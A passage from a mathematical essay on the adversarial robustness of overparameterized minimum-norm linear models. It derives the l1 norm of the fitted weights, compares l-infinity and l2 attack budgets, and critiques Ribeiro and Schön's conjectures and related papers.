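Concentration shows that the l1 norm stays near its mean but doesn't determine the mean's value. Ribeiro and Schön relied on the simulations for that value.

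### Deriving the constant

They estimated c and did not derive it, but its value follows from the rotational symmetry of Φ. Let β have length 1, and let ρ be the squared length of Φβ, which has mean n/m. For an orthogonal projection, the dot product of β with Φβ equals ‖Φβ‖₂², so the part of Φβ along β is exactly ρβ. By Pythagoras, the part perpendicular to β has squared length ρ − ρ². Hence

Φβ = ρβ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)) w

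where w is a unit vector perpendicular to β. Rotations that keep β in place leave the distribution of Φ unchanged. The direction of w is therefore uniformly random among all directions perpendicular to β, and independent of ρ.

The earlier example with the training point (3, 4) illustrates the decomposition. The true weights were (5, 0) and the fitted weights were (1.8, 2.4). Dividing the fitted weights by 5 gives (0.36, 0.48), so ρ = 0.36 and the perpendicular part has length √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48.

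A random unit vector is dense. In Szarek and Wolff (2024), in *Radii of Euclidean Sections of ℓₚ-Balls*, an exact formula gives the average l1 norm over the unit sphere, and it differs from √(2m/π) by a fraction of only about 1/(4m). Requiring w to be perpendicular to β changes this average very little when m is large. Since √(ρ(1 − ρ)) is close to √(n/m) when m is much larger than n, the second term of the decomposition has an l1 norm of about

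√(n/m) × √(2m/π) = √(2n/π)

The number of features cancels. The first term, ρβ, has an l1 norm of at most ρ√m, or about n/√m, which is smaller than the second by a factor of order √(n/m). When m is far above n, it makes no difference whether β is sparse or dense, and for large n the constant is

c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798

This matches the 0.8 in the simulations.

The approximation is even better if β points in a random direction. Then Φβ also points in a random direction, and its mean l1 norm is close to 0.8√n‖β‖₂ for every m from n upward. A simulation that draws β at random would therefore produce a flat line starting at m = n, and would not show that other vectors behave differently.

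### Where the conjecture fails

The conjecture is false as an exact identity for every β. When m = n, the row space is the whole space, so the projection leaves β unchanged. Its l1 norm can then range from 1, if β has a single nonzero entry, to √m, if all entries are equal.

It also fails when there are more features than training points, because the supposed constant differs between vectors β of the same length. At m = 2n, ρ is close to 0.5. If β has one nonzero entry, the perpendicular part has length 0.5 and an l1 norm of about 0.5 × 0.80√m, or 0.56√n. The term ρβ adds only 0.5, which is negligible for large n. If all entries of β equal 1/√m, each entry of Φβ is approximately normal with mean and standard deviation 0.5/√m. The average absolute value of such an entry is 0.58/√m, so the l1 norm is 0.58√m, or 0.82√n.

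When n is large, every other β gives a value between those of these two vectors. The lower value is √(2/π) × √(1 − n/m), which is 0.69 at m = 4n, 0.76 at m = 10n and 0.79 at m = 100n. The conjectured value is therefore off by at most about 13 per cent when m is at least 4n.

The following table shows the average norms of Φβ for n = 100 and ‖β‖₂ = 1, without noise.

| Features m | l2 norm | l1 norm, β with one nonzero entry | l1 norm, β with equal entries |
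|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

As the number of features grows from 400 to 1,000,000, the l2 norm of the weights falls by a factor of 50, while the l1 norm stays between 7 and 8. To shift the model's output by the same amount, an l2 attacker therefore needs a perturbation 50 times larger, while an l-infinity attacker needs one of about the same size.

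The minimum-norm rule also fails to preserve the pattern of the true weights. With 10,000 features, the two true weight vectors in the table have l1 norms of 1 and 100, yet both projections have l1 norms of about 8. For the sparse vector, fitting makes the l2 norm ten times smaller and the l1 norm eight times larger. A model with the true sparse weights would be much more robust to l-infinity attacks than the fitted model, because only one feature would affect its output. The fitted model gives that feature a weight of about 0.01 and spreads the rest of its weight over 9,999 irrelevant features.

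### Every vector in the row space

The conjecture concerns the projection of one fixed vector, but an older result covers every vector in the row space at once, including the weights of models trained on noisy outputs. In 1961 Aryeh Dvoretzky proved that any norm on a space of high enough dimension is nearly proportional to the l2 norm on some subspace of a given smaller dimension. Vitali Milman later showed that a random subspace usually works and calculated how large its dimension can be. For the l1 norm, that dimension can be a fixed fraction of m.

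Indyk and Szarek (2010), in *Almost-Euclidean subspaces of ℓ₁ᴺ via tensor products*, give the result in the form needed here. For some constant C and any accuracy ε between 0 and 1, if

m ≥ Cn/ε²

then in more than 99% of n-dimensional subspaces, every vector v has a norm ratio ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂ within a fraction of about ε of √(2m/π). The set of vectors with an l1 norm of at most 1 has sharp corners on the coordinate axes, where the sparse vectors are. A typical low-dimensional slice through the centre of this set misses the corners and is almost round.

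The condition on m is easiest to explain for Gaussian inputs. Every vector in the row space has the form Xᵀa, where a has n coefficients. For a unit vector a chosen independently of X, the m entries of Xᵀa are independent standard normal variables. Their average absolute value differs from √(2/π) by more than u with probability at most 2exp(−mu²/2). Checking a finite grid of unit vectors is enough to cover all of them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially in n. Added over the grid, these probability bounds have a small total only if mu² is well above n. Indyk and Szarek note that the simplest proofs give a bound that is worse by a factor of log(1/ε), which later work by Gordon and Schechtman removed.

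A version with explicit constants appears in Plan and Vershynin (2013), in *Dimension Reduction by Random Hyperplane Tessellations*. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−mu²/2), for all unit vectors a at once,

|‖Xᵀa‖₁/m − √(2/π)| ≤ 4√(n/m) + u

‖Xᵀa‖₂ lies between √m − √n and √m + √n, up to a small error, so dividing by it turns this into a bound on the norm ratio. For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, every vector in the row space has a norm ratio between about 743 and 854 with probability above 99.8%, and the typical value is 798. For m = 10,000, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 31, while the typical value is 80. It gives no useful lower bound when m is below about 25n.

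Much of this weakness comes from the constant 4. Gordon's comparison inequality, a standard tool for Gaussian matrices, reduces it to 1, which raises the guaranteed ratio at m = 10,000 from 31 to about 58. A tighter proof could not close all of the remaining gap, because the bound has to hold for every vector in the row space, including the least typical one, and not just for β̂.

Halving the error ε takes four times as many features per training point. Paouris, Valettas and Zinn (2017), in *Random version of Dvoretzky's theorem in ℓₚⁿ*, describe the ε² dependence as correct for random subspaces and the l1 norm. They also give a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in ε²m. Plan and Vershynin described it as unknown whether a specially chosen subspace could do better, but that question does not affect a row space that comes from random data.

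The theorem and the lemma on the l2 norm of a random projection together also prove a corrected version of the conjecture. The norm ratio of Φβ is close to √(2m/π), and the l2 norm of Φβ is close to √(n/m)‖β‖₂, so its l1 norm is close to √(2n/π)‖β‖₂. This holds for every β if n is large and m is much larger than n.

### Inputs that are not rotationally invariant

The theorem applies when the row space is a uniformly random subspace, as it is for rotationally invariant inputs. The lengths of the training inputs don't matter, because rescaling an input leaves the row space unchanged. The theorem therefore holds for the Gaussian inputs with random scale factors, for which Ribeiro and Schön's bound on the l2 norm fails. For these inputs, ‖β̂‖₁ grows along with ‖β̂‖₂.

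Random inputs produce row spaces that are almost as dense as possible, as measured by the smallest norm ratio among the vectors in the space. Individual vectors can reach a ratio of √m, but Szarek and Wolff prove that every subspace of large dimension contains a vector whose ratio is at most slightly above √(2m/π). For n = 100, the excess is at most 0.25 per cent.

But row spaces can be much sparser than this. Szarek and Wolff also show that every n-dimensional subspace contains a vector with a norm ratio of at least √n, and a subspace spanned by n coordinate axes has no vector with a higher ratio. Such row spaces arise when each training input has only one nonzero feature.

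Isotropic inputs alone do not keep the l1 norm from shrinking as features are added. Suppose each input has one nonzero feature, chosen at random and equal to √m or −√m with equal probability, which makes the inputs isotropic. If m is much larger than n², the n training inputs almost certainly use different features, and the fitted model has at most n nonzero weights. Fitting the noise changes each of these weights by about σ/√m, so the noise part has an l1 norm of about 0.8σn/√m if the noise is normal. If the true weights are equal and have an l2 norm of 1, the signal part has an l1 norm of n/√m. Both parts shrink as 1/√m, so adding features helps against l-infinity attacks as much as against l2 attacks.

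Independent features keep the l1 norm from shrinking to zero, even if they are not Gaussian. Suppose the n training outputs y are fixed and the added features are irrelevant, independent, and have mean zero and variance one. As the number of features m grows, XXᵀ/m approaches the identity matrix by the law of large numbers, and ‖β̂‖₁ approaches the average absolute value of the dot product between one new feature's training values and y. This limit is positive unless all the outputs are zero. For features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, it lies between 0.71‖y‖₂ and ‖y‖₂. If most values of each feature are zero, the limit can be much lower, but the l1 norm still levels off above zero.

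### The fitted weights with their noise

Ribeiro and Schön handled the noise by treating it as a possible error in ‖Φβ‖₁. They bounded the l1 norm of the noise part of the weights by √m times its l2 norm, then added this bound to ‖Φβ‖₁ for an upper limit on ‖β̂‖₁ and subtracted it for a lower limit. When m is much larger than n, the lower limit is about

0.8r√n − σ√n

They concluded that ‖β̂‖₁ is of order √n if r is greater than σ. However, the lower limit is positive only if r is greater than about 1.25σ, and it is negative in their simulation, where r = σ. The subtraction allows for the worst case, in which the noise weights cancel the signal weights feature by feature, but independent noise does not tend to do this.

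The theorem about all vectors in the row space avoids the problem. Since β̂ lies in the row space whatever the outputs are, its l1 norm is close to √(2m/π) times its l2 norm. Combining this with the limit formula for ‖β̂‖₂² from Hastie and colleagues gives

‖β̂‖₁ ≈ √(2m/π) × √(r²n/m + σ²n/(m − n))

As m grows, the l1 norm approaches √(2n/π) × √(r² + σ²), which matches the rough estimate 0.8‖y‖₂. Noise therefore raises the l1 norm. This result requires neither the conjecture nor a condition on the signal-to-noise ratio, and it holds whether or not the noise depends on the inputs, as long as the l2 norm is known. The same ratio of l1 to l2 norm applies to gradient descent from zero weights if training stops early, because those weights also lie in the row space.

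The next table applies the formula to Ribeiro and Schön's set-up, with n = 100, r = σ = 1 and δ = 2. It assumes normally distributed errors and true weights that point in a random direction, which makes the norm ratio accurate even at small m.

| Features m | ‖β̂‖₂ | ‖β̂‖₁ | l2 adversarial risk | l-infinity adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 836 |
| 400 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 652 |
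| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 592 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 565 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 2 under either attack. As features are added, the fitted model's l2 adversarial risk approaches 2, while its l-infinity risk settles at about 562. The attack budget of 2 lets an l-infinity attacker move every feature by two standard deviations, so the size of these risks is a poor guide to realistic attacks. With a budget of 0.1, the l-infinity risk would settle at about 5.8, still nearly three times the risk of always predicting zero.

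At m = 10,000, the calculation predicts a simulated risk of 565, which is 64 per cent of the upper bound of 886. Most of the gap comes from replacing the norm ratio of about 0.8√m with its maximum of √m. The curves for the risk and the bound look close together on a logarithmic scale that covers several powers of ten.

In all of these results, the length r of the true weights is fixed. If each new feature instead has a true weight of the same typical size, r grows as √m, and so does the l1 norm of the fitted weights. Additional features then help an l-infinity attacker but not an l2 attacker.

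With r and the budget fixed, the l-infinity risk in the table falls slightly as features are added, then levels off. But in the simulation that opens Ribeiro and Schön's paper, the l-infinity risk keeps growing with m. There they divide the inputs by √m and keep δ the same, so the attack grows relative to each feature as m increases.

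## How much of the difference comes from the size of the attack budget?

For a minimum-norm model with isotropic features, the budget accounts for nearly all of the difference. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of δ can move all m features by δ, a change of Euclidean length δ√m, while an l2 attacker with the same budget is limited to length δ. If the l2 budget is raised to δ√m, the effects of both attacks level off as m grows, and the l2 attack is about 25 per cent stronger. The effects are this close because the fitted weights are dense. On sparse weights, the effects of attacks of equal length can differ by a factor of up to √m.

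### Dividing the inputs by a factor

Dividing the inputs in Ribeiro and Schön's opening simulation by √m, or by any positive factor η, multiplies the weights β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y by η, because Xᵀ is divided by η and the inverse is multiplied by η². The predictions and the ordinary risk stay the same, since (ηβ̂)ᵀ(x/η) = β̂ᵀx. But both norms of the weights are also multiplied by η, so with budget δ, an ℓ2 attack can shift a prediction by up to ηδ‖β̂‖₂ and an ℓ∞ attack by up to ηδ‖β̂‖₁.

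Dividing the inputs of a linear model by η and multiplying its weights by η leaves its predictions unchanged, but an attack with budget δ then has the same effect as an attack with budget ηδ on the original model. Suppose a model predicts flat prices from floor area. If the area is in square metres, a budget of 1 lets an attacker misstate it by one square metre. If the area is in hundreds of square metres, the weight is 100 times larger, and the same budget allows an error of 100 square metres.

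Ribeiro and Schön let the factor depend on the number of features, m, and write it η(m). They consider two choices, each of which keeps one norm of a typical input constant as m grows. The squared l2 norm of an isotropic input averages m, so dividing the input by √m keeps its typical l2 norm near 1. The l-infinity norm grows roughly as √(log m) for Gaussian features, so the second choice is to divide by √(log m). Without this scaling, going from 100 Gaussian features to 10,000 raises the typical l2 norm from 10 to 100, but the typical l-infinity norm only from about 2.7 to 4.0.

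The paper gives the √(log m) rate for all isotropic sub-Gaussian inputs, which is too broad because √(log m) is only an upper limit on how fast their l-infinity norm can grow. For example, features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability are isotropic and sub-Gaussian, but their largest absolute value is 1 for every m. Features with a fixed range, such as pixel values, don't need to be divided by √(log m) to keep the l-infinity norm roughly constant.

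The next table combines the two scalings with the rates for the weights' norms, which are √(n/m) for l2 and √n for l1. Each entry is the largest shift in the prediction, up to a constant, when m is well above n and when n, δ, the length of the true weights and the noise stay fixed.

| Inputs divided by | What stays constant | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | Typical size of each feature | √(n/m) | √n |
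| √(log m) | Typical l-infinity norm of the input | √(n log m / m) | √(n log m) |
| √m | Typical l2 norm of the input | √n | √(nm) |

In every row the l-infinity effect is √m times the l2 effect, because η multiplies both norms of the weights equally. Scaling the inputs therefore cannot change this ratio, only whether the effects grow or shrink as m grows. Dividing by √m is just enough to stop the l2 effect from falling, and it makes the l-infinity effect grow without limit.

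All six entries in the table also contain √n. Ribeiro and Schön point out that more training data makes the model less robust to the l2 attack when inputs are divided by √m. The table shows the same effect for both attacks under every scaling, as long as m stays well above n.

They simulated the l-infinity attack under both scalings, with n = 100, δ = 0.1, r = σ = 1 and ten repetitions. They attribute the curves to the growth of the l1 norm, which is proportional to √m under one scaling and to √(log m) under the other. The table below shows the risks that the limit formulas predict for this set-up, assuming normally distributed errors and true weights that point in a random direction. The first and last columns of risks were added for comparison.

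| Features m | l-infinity risk, no scaling | l-infinity risk, √(log m) | l-infinity risk, √m | l2 risk, √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.9 | 20.6 | 434 | 9.9 |
| 400 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 652 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 18.2 | 1,430 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 21.5 | 13,100 | 7.2 |

Dividing the features by √m turns the budget of 0.1 into two standard deviations per feature at m = 400 and ten at m = 10,000. An attacker with a budget of ten standard deviations can replace the input altogether, so the risk of 13,100 has little to do with small perturbations. Dividing by √(log m) only raises the budget from 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations between the first row and the last. The risk in that column also eventually grows without limit, but it would reach only about 29 at a million features.

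### Giving both attackers the same length

In m dimensions, the changes open to an l-infinity attacker with budget δ form a cube whose corners lie δ√m from its centre. An l2 attacker with a budget of δ√m can therefore make all of these changes and many more. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this relation to extend an analysis of l2 attacks to l-infinity attacks. This is valid for guarantees of robustness, because a model that withstands every change of l2 length up to δ√m also withstands every change in the cube. The relation does not show that the two attacks are equally harmful, because an l2 attack of that length may do more damage than any l-infinity attack with budget δ.

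For a linear model, the formulas for the two shifts show how much is lost. The l2 attacker with the longer budget shifts the prediction by δ√m‖β‖₂ and the l-infinity attacker by δ‖β‖₁, so the l2 attack is stronger by a factor of

√m‖β‖₂/‖β‖₁

This factor is √m divided by the norm ratio. For dense random weights, the norm ratio is √(2m/π), so the factor is √(π/2), or about 1.25. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the factor is 1 and the two attacks are equally strong. With 10,000 features, the factor is 10 if 100 of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, and 100 if only one weight is nonzero.

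No single ratio of l2 budget to l-infinity budget makes the attacks equally strong on both dense and sparse weights, so fixing the ratio in advance assumes something about the weights. With a single nonzero weight, the attacks are equally strong when the two budgets are equal. With Gaussian weights, the l2 budget must be about 0.8√m times as large as the l-infinity budget.

For the minimum-norm model, the larger l2 budget removes the difference in trend. The l2 norm of the weights falls as 1/√m while the budget grows as √m, so the l2 effect levels off at δ√(n(r² + σ²)). The l-infinity effect levels off at 0.8 times that value. The first and last columns of risks in the table above show this comparison, because dividing the inputs by √m has the same effect as multiplying the l2 budget by √m. The l2 risk falls from 9.9 to 7.2 and the l-infinity risk from 7.9 to 5.8.

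So the claim that adding features protects against l2 attacks but not l-infinity attacks holds only when both budgets are fixed. The density of the fitted weights does not depend on either budget. Suppose only one feature has a nonzero true weight, of size r, and some other training rule recovered it exactly. An l-infinity attacker could then shift the prediction by δr for any m, and an l2 attacker with the longer budget of δ√m could shift it by δr√m. The minimum-norm rule instead spreads the weight over all the features, which is why the two attacks shift the prediction by such similar amounts.

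### Other exchange rates

The distance to the corners of the cube is not the only basis for a conversion. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which trains neural networks with guarantees against attack, gives the l2 ball roughly the same volume as the l-infinity cube. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the formula

δ₂ = √(m/π) δ∞

where δ₂ and δ∞ are the two budgets. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, an l-infinity budget of 0.1 becomes an l2 budget of 1.58. That is about half of 3.24, the paper's lower bound on the distance between any two digits in the data. For CIFAR, the paper converts 2/255 into 36/255, which fits an image with 1,024 values. A CIFAR image has 3,072, counting its three colour channels, and the formula then gives about 63/255.

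With this conversion formula, the l-infinity attack is stronger on dense weights by a factor of √2. The formula deliberately overstates the l2 radius. If the volumes are exactly equal and m is large, the l2 budget is √(2m/(πe)) times the l-infinity budget, where e is about 2.718, and the l-infinity attack is stronger by a factor of √e, or about 1.65. In high dimensions, most of a cube's volume is much closer to the center than the corners are, so a ball of equal volume falls well short of the corners.

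So the convention determines which attack is stronger on dense weights. But the corner and volume rules both multiply the budget by a constant times √m, so under either rule the ratio between the two effects stays the same as m grows.

A third convention sets each attacker's budget to the same fraction of the input's norm, using the l2 norm for the l2 attacker and the l-infinity norm for the l-infinity attacker. The relevant entries in the table of growth rates are the l2 entry for √m and the l-infinity entry for √(log m). The l2 effect stays at √n, while the l-infinity effect grows as √(n log m). For Gaussian features, the l-infinity attack is about 2.5 times as strong as the l2 attack at m = 400 and 3.2 times as strong at m = 10,000. This advantage grows very slowly with m, and it does not grow if the features are +1 or −1.

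The same l-infinity budget allows a greater Euclidean (l2) length on a larger image. The common budget of 8/255 on CIFAR allows a length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. On a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it allows about 12.2. An l2 budget of 1.74 would therefore be much tighter on the photograph than an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used this conversion when testing neural-network models that predict brain responses to photographs. They paired an l-infinity budget of 3/255 with an l2 budget of 5 (the exact product is 4.56). Across models, subjects and brain regions, the changes in predicted response under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.97, although the ranking of the models differed slightly. So largely the same predictions are fragile under both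 attacks, but one attack could still be stronger, because doubling all of its effects would leave the correlation unchanged.

### The charge of mismatched norms

Ribeiro and Schön call it a mismatch when an l-infinity attacker's budget grows in proportion to the l2 norm of the input. This mismatch produces the fastest growth in the table of rates, √(nm), and they describe it as the source of the most pathological results. They write that influential examples have the same mismatch, often hidden in the argument, and name the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues and *Robustness May Be At Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras and colleagues. Ribeiro and Schön's own opening simulation and the example with many weak features that they adapted from Tsipras and colleagues also have it.

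It is hard to argue that Goodfellow and colleagues used a mismatched attack budget in their image experiments. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 at any resolution, so the l-infinity norm of an image hardly changes with the number of pixels, and a fixed budget per pixel already matches it. Their prediction that the shift in the model's output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, m, assumes that the average weight stays constant. But in a minimum-norm model with isotropic features, the weights shrink as 1/m, or as 1/√m if the inputs are divided by √m.

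Whether a growing Euclidean length counts as a mismatch depends on what limits the attacker. If each feature comes from its own sensor and an attacker can push every reading to the edge of its tolerance, adding sensors allows a change with a larger Euclidean length. A fixed l-infinity budget on unscaled features describes this case, and the effect on a minimum-norm model levels off. If the attacker has a fixed amount of energy to spend across all the sensors, a fixed l2 budget applies and adding sensors helps the defender. It is harder to think of an attacker who can change each sensor's reading by an amount that grows as √m as sensors are added.

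Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, took Goodfellow and colleagues to mean that high-dimensional models are fragile because equal noise in every feature adds up to a large Euclidean distance. They replied that this distance is of limited interest, because the classes and the data points also lie farther apart in higher dimensions. Their artificial data has two Gaussian classes whose centres differ by 1 in each of the m features, which puts the centres √m apart. They therefore divided each example's distance from the decision boundary by √m before comparing models.

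They resized MNIST images of 3s and 7s to four sizes between 10 × 10 and 36 × 36 pixels and trained logistic regression on each size, increasing the penalty on large weights in proportion to the number of pixels. The normalised distances were almost the same at every size. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's result for enlarged digits, whose extra pixels were also redundant.

The same paper also gives a reason to expect fragility after the correction. If each weight is +1 or −1 at random, the decision boundary is a plane through the origin at a typical distance of about 0.8 from the point (1, 1, …, 1), whatever the number of features m. The best plane through the origin is √m away. Dividing by √m makes these distances 0.8/√m for the random plane and 1 for the best one. For these weights, the normalised distance is exactly the l-infinity distance, so with 10,000 features an attacker typically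 needs to change each feature by only 0.008. The correction accounts for the attack's length growing with the number of features, but the attacker still benefits from choosing the sign of each change.

### Classifiers under attacks of equal length

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) compares the two attacks on linear classifiers and finds the l2 attack stronger. In its main setting, the inputs are Gaussian and each of the m features has variance 1/m, so a typical input has length 1. A true linear rule assigns the labels, and the classifier learns from n examples. The l2 attacker has a budget of κ/√m and the l-infinity attacker has a budget of κ/m, with the same κ. The l-infinity attacker can change every feature by κ/m, which gives a Euclidean length of √m × κ/m = κ/√m, so both attackers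 can move an input the same maximum distance. In the limit of large m, an attacker could flip every label if the budgets shrank more slowly than this, and almost none if they shrank faster.

They measure robust error, the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong under attack. It was higher for l2 attacks than for l-infinity attacks, both in the limit formulas and in ten simulations with 500 features. They conclude that the geometry of the norm affects vulnerability beyond the difference in budgets. In their formulas, an l2 attack moves the classifier's output by κ standard deviations, and an l-infinity attack moves it by √(2/π)κ, or about 0.80κ. The ratio between them is the same factor of 1.25 found for dense weights, so raising the l-infinity budget by a quarter would give the two attacks the same robust error.

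That equivalence holds however the classifier was trained, provided its weights are dense in this sense. The paper is inconsistent about the training. The caption of the comparison figure describes training without attacks, while the appendix describes tuning the strength of an attack used in training. Because of the equivalence, the ordering should be the same either way. The ordering was also the same in a second model, in which the features are noisy versions of hidden variables and the attacker changes the hidden variables.

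The study mainly concerns consistent attacks, which change the classifier's decision but not the score that the true rule assigns to the input. The change to the input must be perpendicular to the true weights, so the attacker can exploit only the component of the fitted weights that is also perpendicular to them. If the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true weights is 0.8, a consistent l2 attack moves the output by 0.6κ standard deviations, compared with κ for an unrestricted one. More training data brings the two weight vectors closer together, so the error under consistent attacks fell faster with n than the ordinary robust error did. Vilucchio and colleagues report that, with as many training points as features, a consistent l2 attack needs a κ of about 1 to flip half of the labels. At m = 500, this is a change of about 4.5 per cent of the input's length.

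For these inputs, the output of a linear classifier without an offset is normally distributed, and unrestricted attackers can flip the label whenever the largest shift they can cause exceeds the output's distance from zero. At κ = 1, an l2 attacker can therefore flip 68 per cent of the labels, whatever the weights. An l-infinity attacker of the same strength can flip about 58 per cent if the weights are dense, but less than 4 per cent if the classifier uses only one of the 500 features.

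## Can a linear model gain accuracy while losing robustness to l-infinity attacks?

Yes, this can happen even with a fixed attack budget, if each new feature carries information that the others lack. The model then has to rely on all of them, and the l1 norm of its weights grows. Ribeiro and Schön's two examples of this are weaker evidence. In both, many features repeat the same information, and the l-infinity risk grows only because the budget grows relative to each feature.

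Isotropic features cannot answer the question, because overparameterized models predict poorly on them. The limit formulas of Hastie and colleagues show that a minimum-norm model has lower risk than always predicting zero only if r is greater than σ and m/n exceeds r²/(r² − σ²). The l-infinity simulations used r = σ = 1, so none of their overparameterized models should beat always predicting zero, even without an attacker. Even with the stronger signal of the l2 simulation, the best overparameterized model does only slightly better than predicting zero and far worse than a small model with plenty of data. Ribeiro and Schön accept that one could dismiss the weakness of such models as irrelevant in practice, so they looked for cases where adding features improves accuracy.

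### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem with labels y = ±1. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of m weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all m has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√m. If η = 3/√m, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

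An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes each feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, as if the label were flipped, so a classifier that averages the weak features is wrong more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, the attacker changes each one by 0.06 standard deviations. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is at least 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

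The budget in this example shrinks as features are added, so the objection that the budget is mismatched does not apply. But the features also get weaker, which keeps the accuracy the same for every m. The effect of adding features is easier to see with η fixed, so the next table gives the accuracy of the averaging classifier for η = 0.05.

| Weak features m | No attack | l-infinity budget 0.025 | l-infinity budget 0.1 |
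|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 60% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 79% | 6% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | nearly 0% |

More features help against an attack budget below η and hurt against one above it. Tsipras and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb that a feature is useful to a linear classifier under attack roughly if its correlation with the label, |E[yxᵢ]|, is at least as large as the budget. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that, if the attack is moderate, linear classifiers trained on attacked examples can come close to the best possible accuracy both with and without an attacker, even though they overfit noisy training data.

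Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits with a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s. They first trained it on only the pixels most correlated with the label, then retrained it with more and more of the less correlated pixels. Past a certain point, accuracy rose and l-infinity robustness fell. Pixel values have the same range throughout, so input scaling can't explain the result.

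With all 784 pixels, the classifier got 92.1% of test digits right without an attack and 15.0% right under an l-infinity attack of size 0.2. The table with these figures contains at least one error, because it lists a second classifier, trained on attacked digits, as more accurate on test digits with an attack (74.65%) than without one (70.05%), and a worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy.

### The regression version

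Ribeiro and Schön turned the weak features into a regression problem. The output y is a standard normal variable, and each of the m features has mean y/√m and standard deviation 1/√m. If every weight is 1/√m, the m contributions of y/m add up to y, and the noise in the prediction has variance 1/m, so the risk is 1/m. The weights have an l2 norm of 1 and an l1 norm of √m, which gives the following risks for δ = 0.1.

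| Features m | Ordinary risk | l2 adversarial risk | l-infinity adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 100 |

The model becomes almost perfectly accurate when there is no attacker, but it becomes useless under an l-infinity attack. Ribeiro and Schön found a similar pattern when they replaced these ideal weights with a minimum-norm fit to training data.

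At m = 10,000, however, the budget is ten times the noise in each feature and about seven times the feature's overall standard deviation. Lowering every feature by 0.1 gives exactly the input that the same noise would produce if y were 10 lower, a change of ten standard deviations in y. No predictor, linear or not, could closely match the true output and also be unaffected by this attack.

*Overparametrized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro, 2023) presents the same example without input scaling and labels it "mismatched". Each feature has mean y and standard deviation 1, each weight is 1/m, and the attack budget grows as √m. If we instead hold the budget at 0.1, the l-infinity attack shifts the prediction by 0.1 for every m, because the l1 norm of the weights is always 1. The l-infinity risk then falls from 0.036 at 100 features to 0.012 at 10,000. Accuracy and robustness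 improve together because more readings of the same quantity reduce the noise without letting the attacker shift the prediction further than with a single feature of weight 1.

### Features that each add new information

The result is different if the features are not redundant. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 independent standard normal features, each multiplied by 0.01, so the output has variance 1. A model uses m of these features with their correct weights and ignores the rest. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, and the inputs are not rescaled.

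| Features used m | Ordinary risk | l2 adversarial risk | l-infinity adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |

Here accuracy rises while l-infinity robustness falls under a fixed budget. The l1 norm of the weights is m/100, and the model cannot reduce it without losing part of the signal. The l2 norm only rises from 0.1 to 1, so the gain in accuracy outweighs the stronger l2 attack. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2014) describes this situation, in which the average weight stays the same as features are added. Against an l-infinity attacker, the full model beats a constant prediction of zero only if the budget is below 0.01.

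The example assumes that the model has the correct weights. Learning all 10,000 accurately would require more training points than features, so overparameterization does not cause this model's fragility.

### The latent-space model

For a case where an overparameterized model really does predict better, Ribeiro and Schön used a latent-space model, in which the features are noisy readings of d hidden variables z:

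x = Wz + u and y = θᵀz + ξ

The hidden variables and the reading noise u are independent and standard normal, and ξ is noise in the output. The columns of the m × d matrix W are perpendicular, and each has squared length m/d. This keeps the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs constant as m grows. Apart from the scaling, the weak-features example is the case with one hidden variable and no output noise.

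The simulations of this model used d = 20, n = 200, δ = 0.1 and output noise of variance 0.1, with each run repeated ten times. Once the number of features m exceeded the number of training points n, the test error kept falling as m grew, to well below its level when m was smaller than n. The l2 adversarial risk also fell, whether the inputs were divided by √m or by √(log m). The l-infinity risk grew in proportion to m under the √m scaling and stayed roughly flat under the √(log m) scaling.

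The limit formulas for features with unequal variances reproduce this pattern. The table below assumes that θ has length 1, W spreads each hidden variable over all the features at random, and the errors are normally distributed. The paper's comparison does not include the last column, which is added here.

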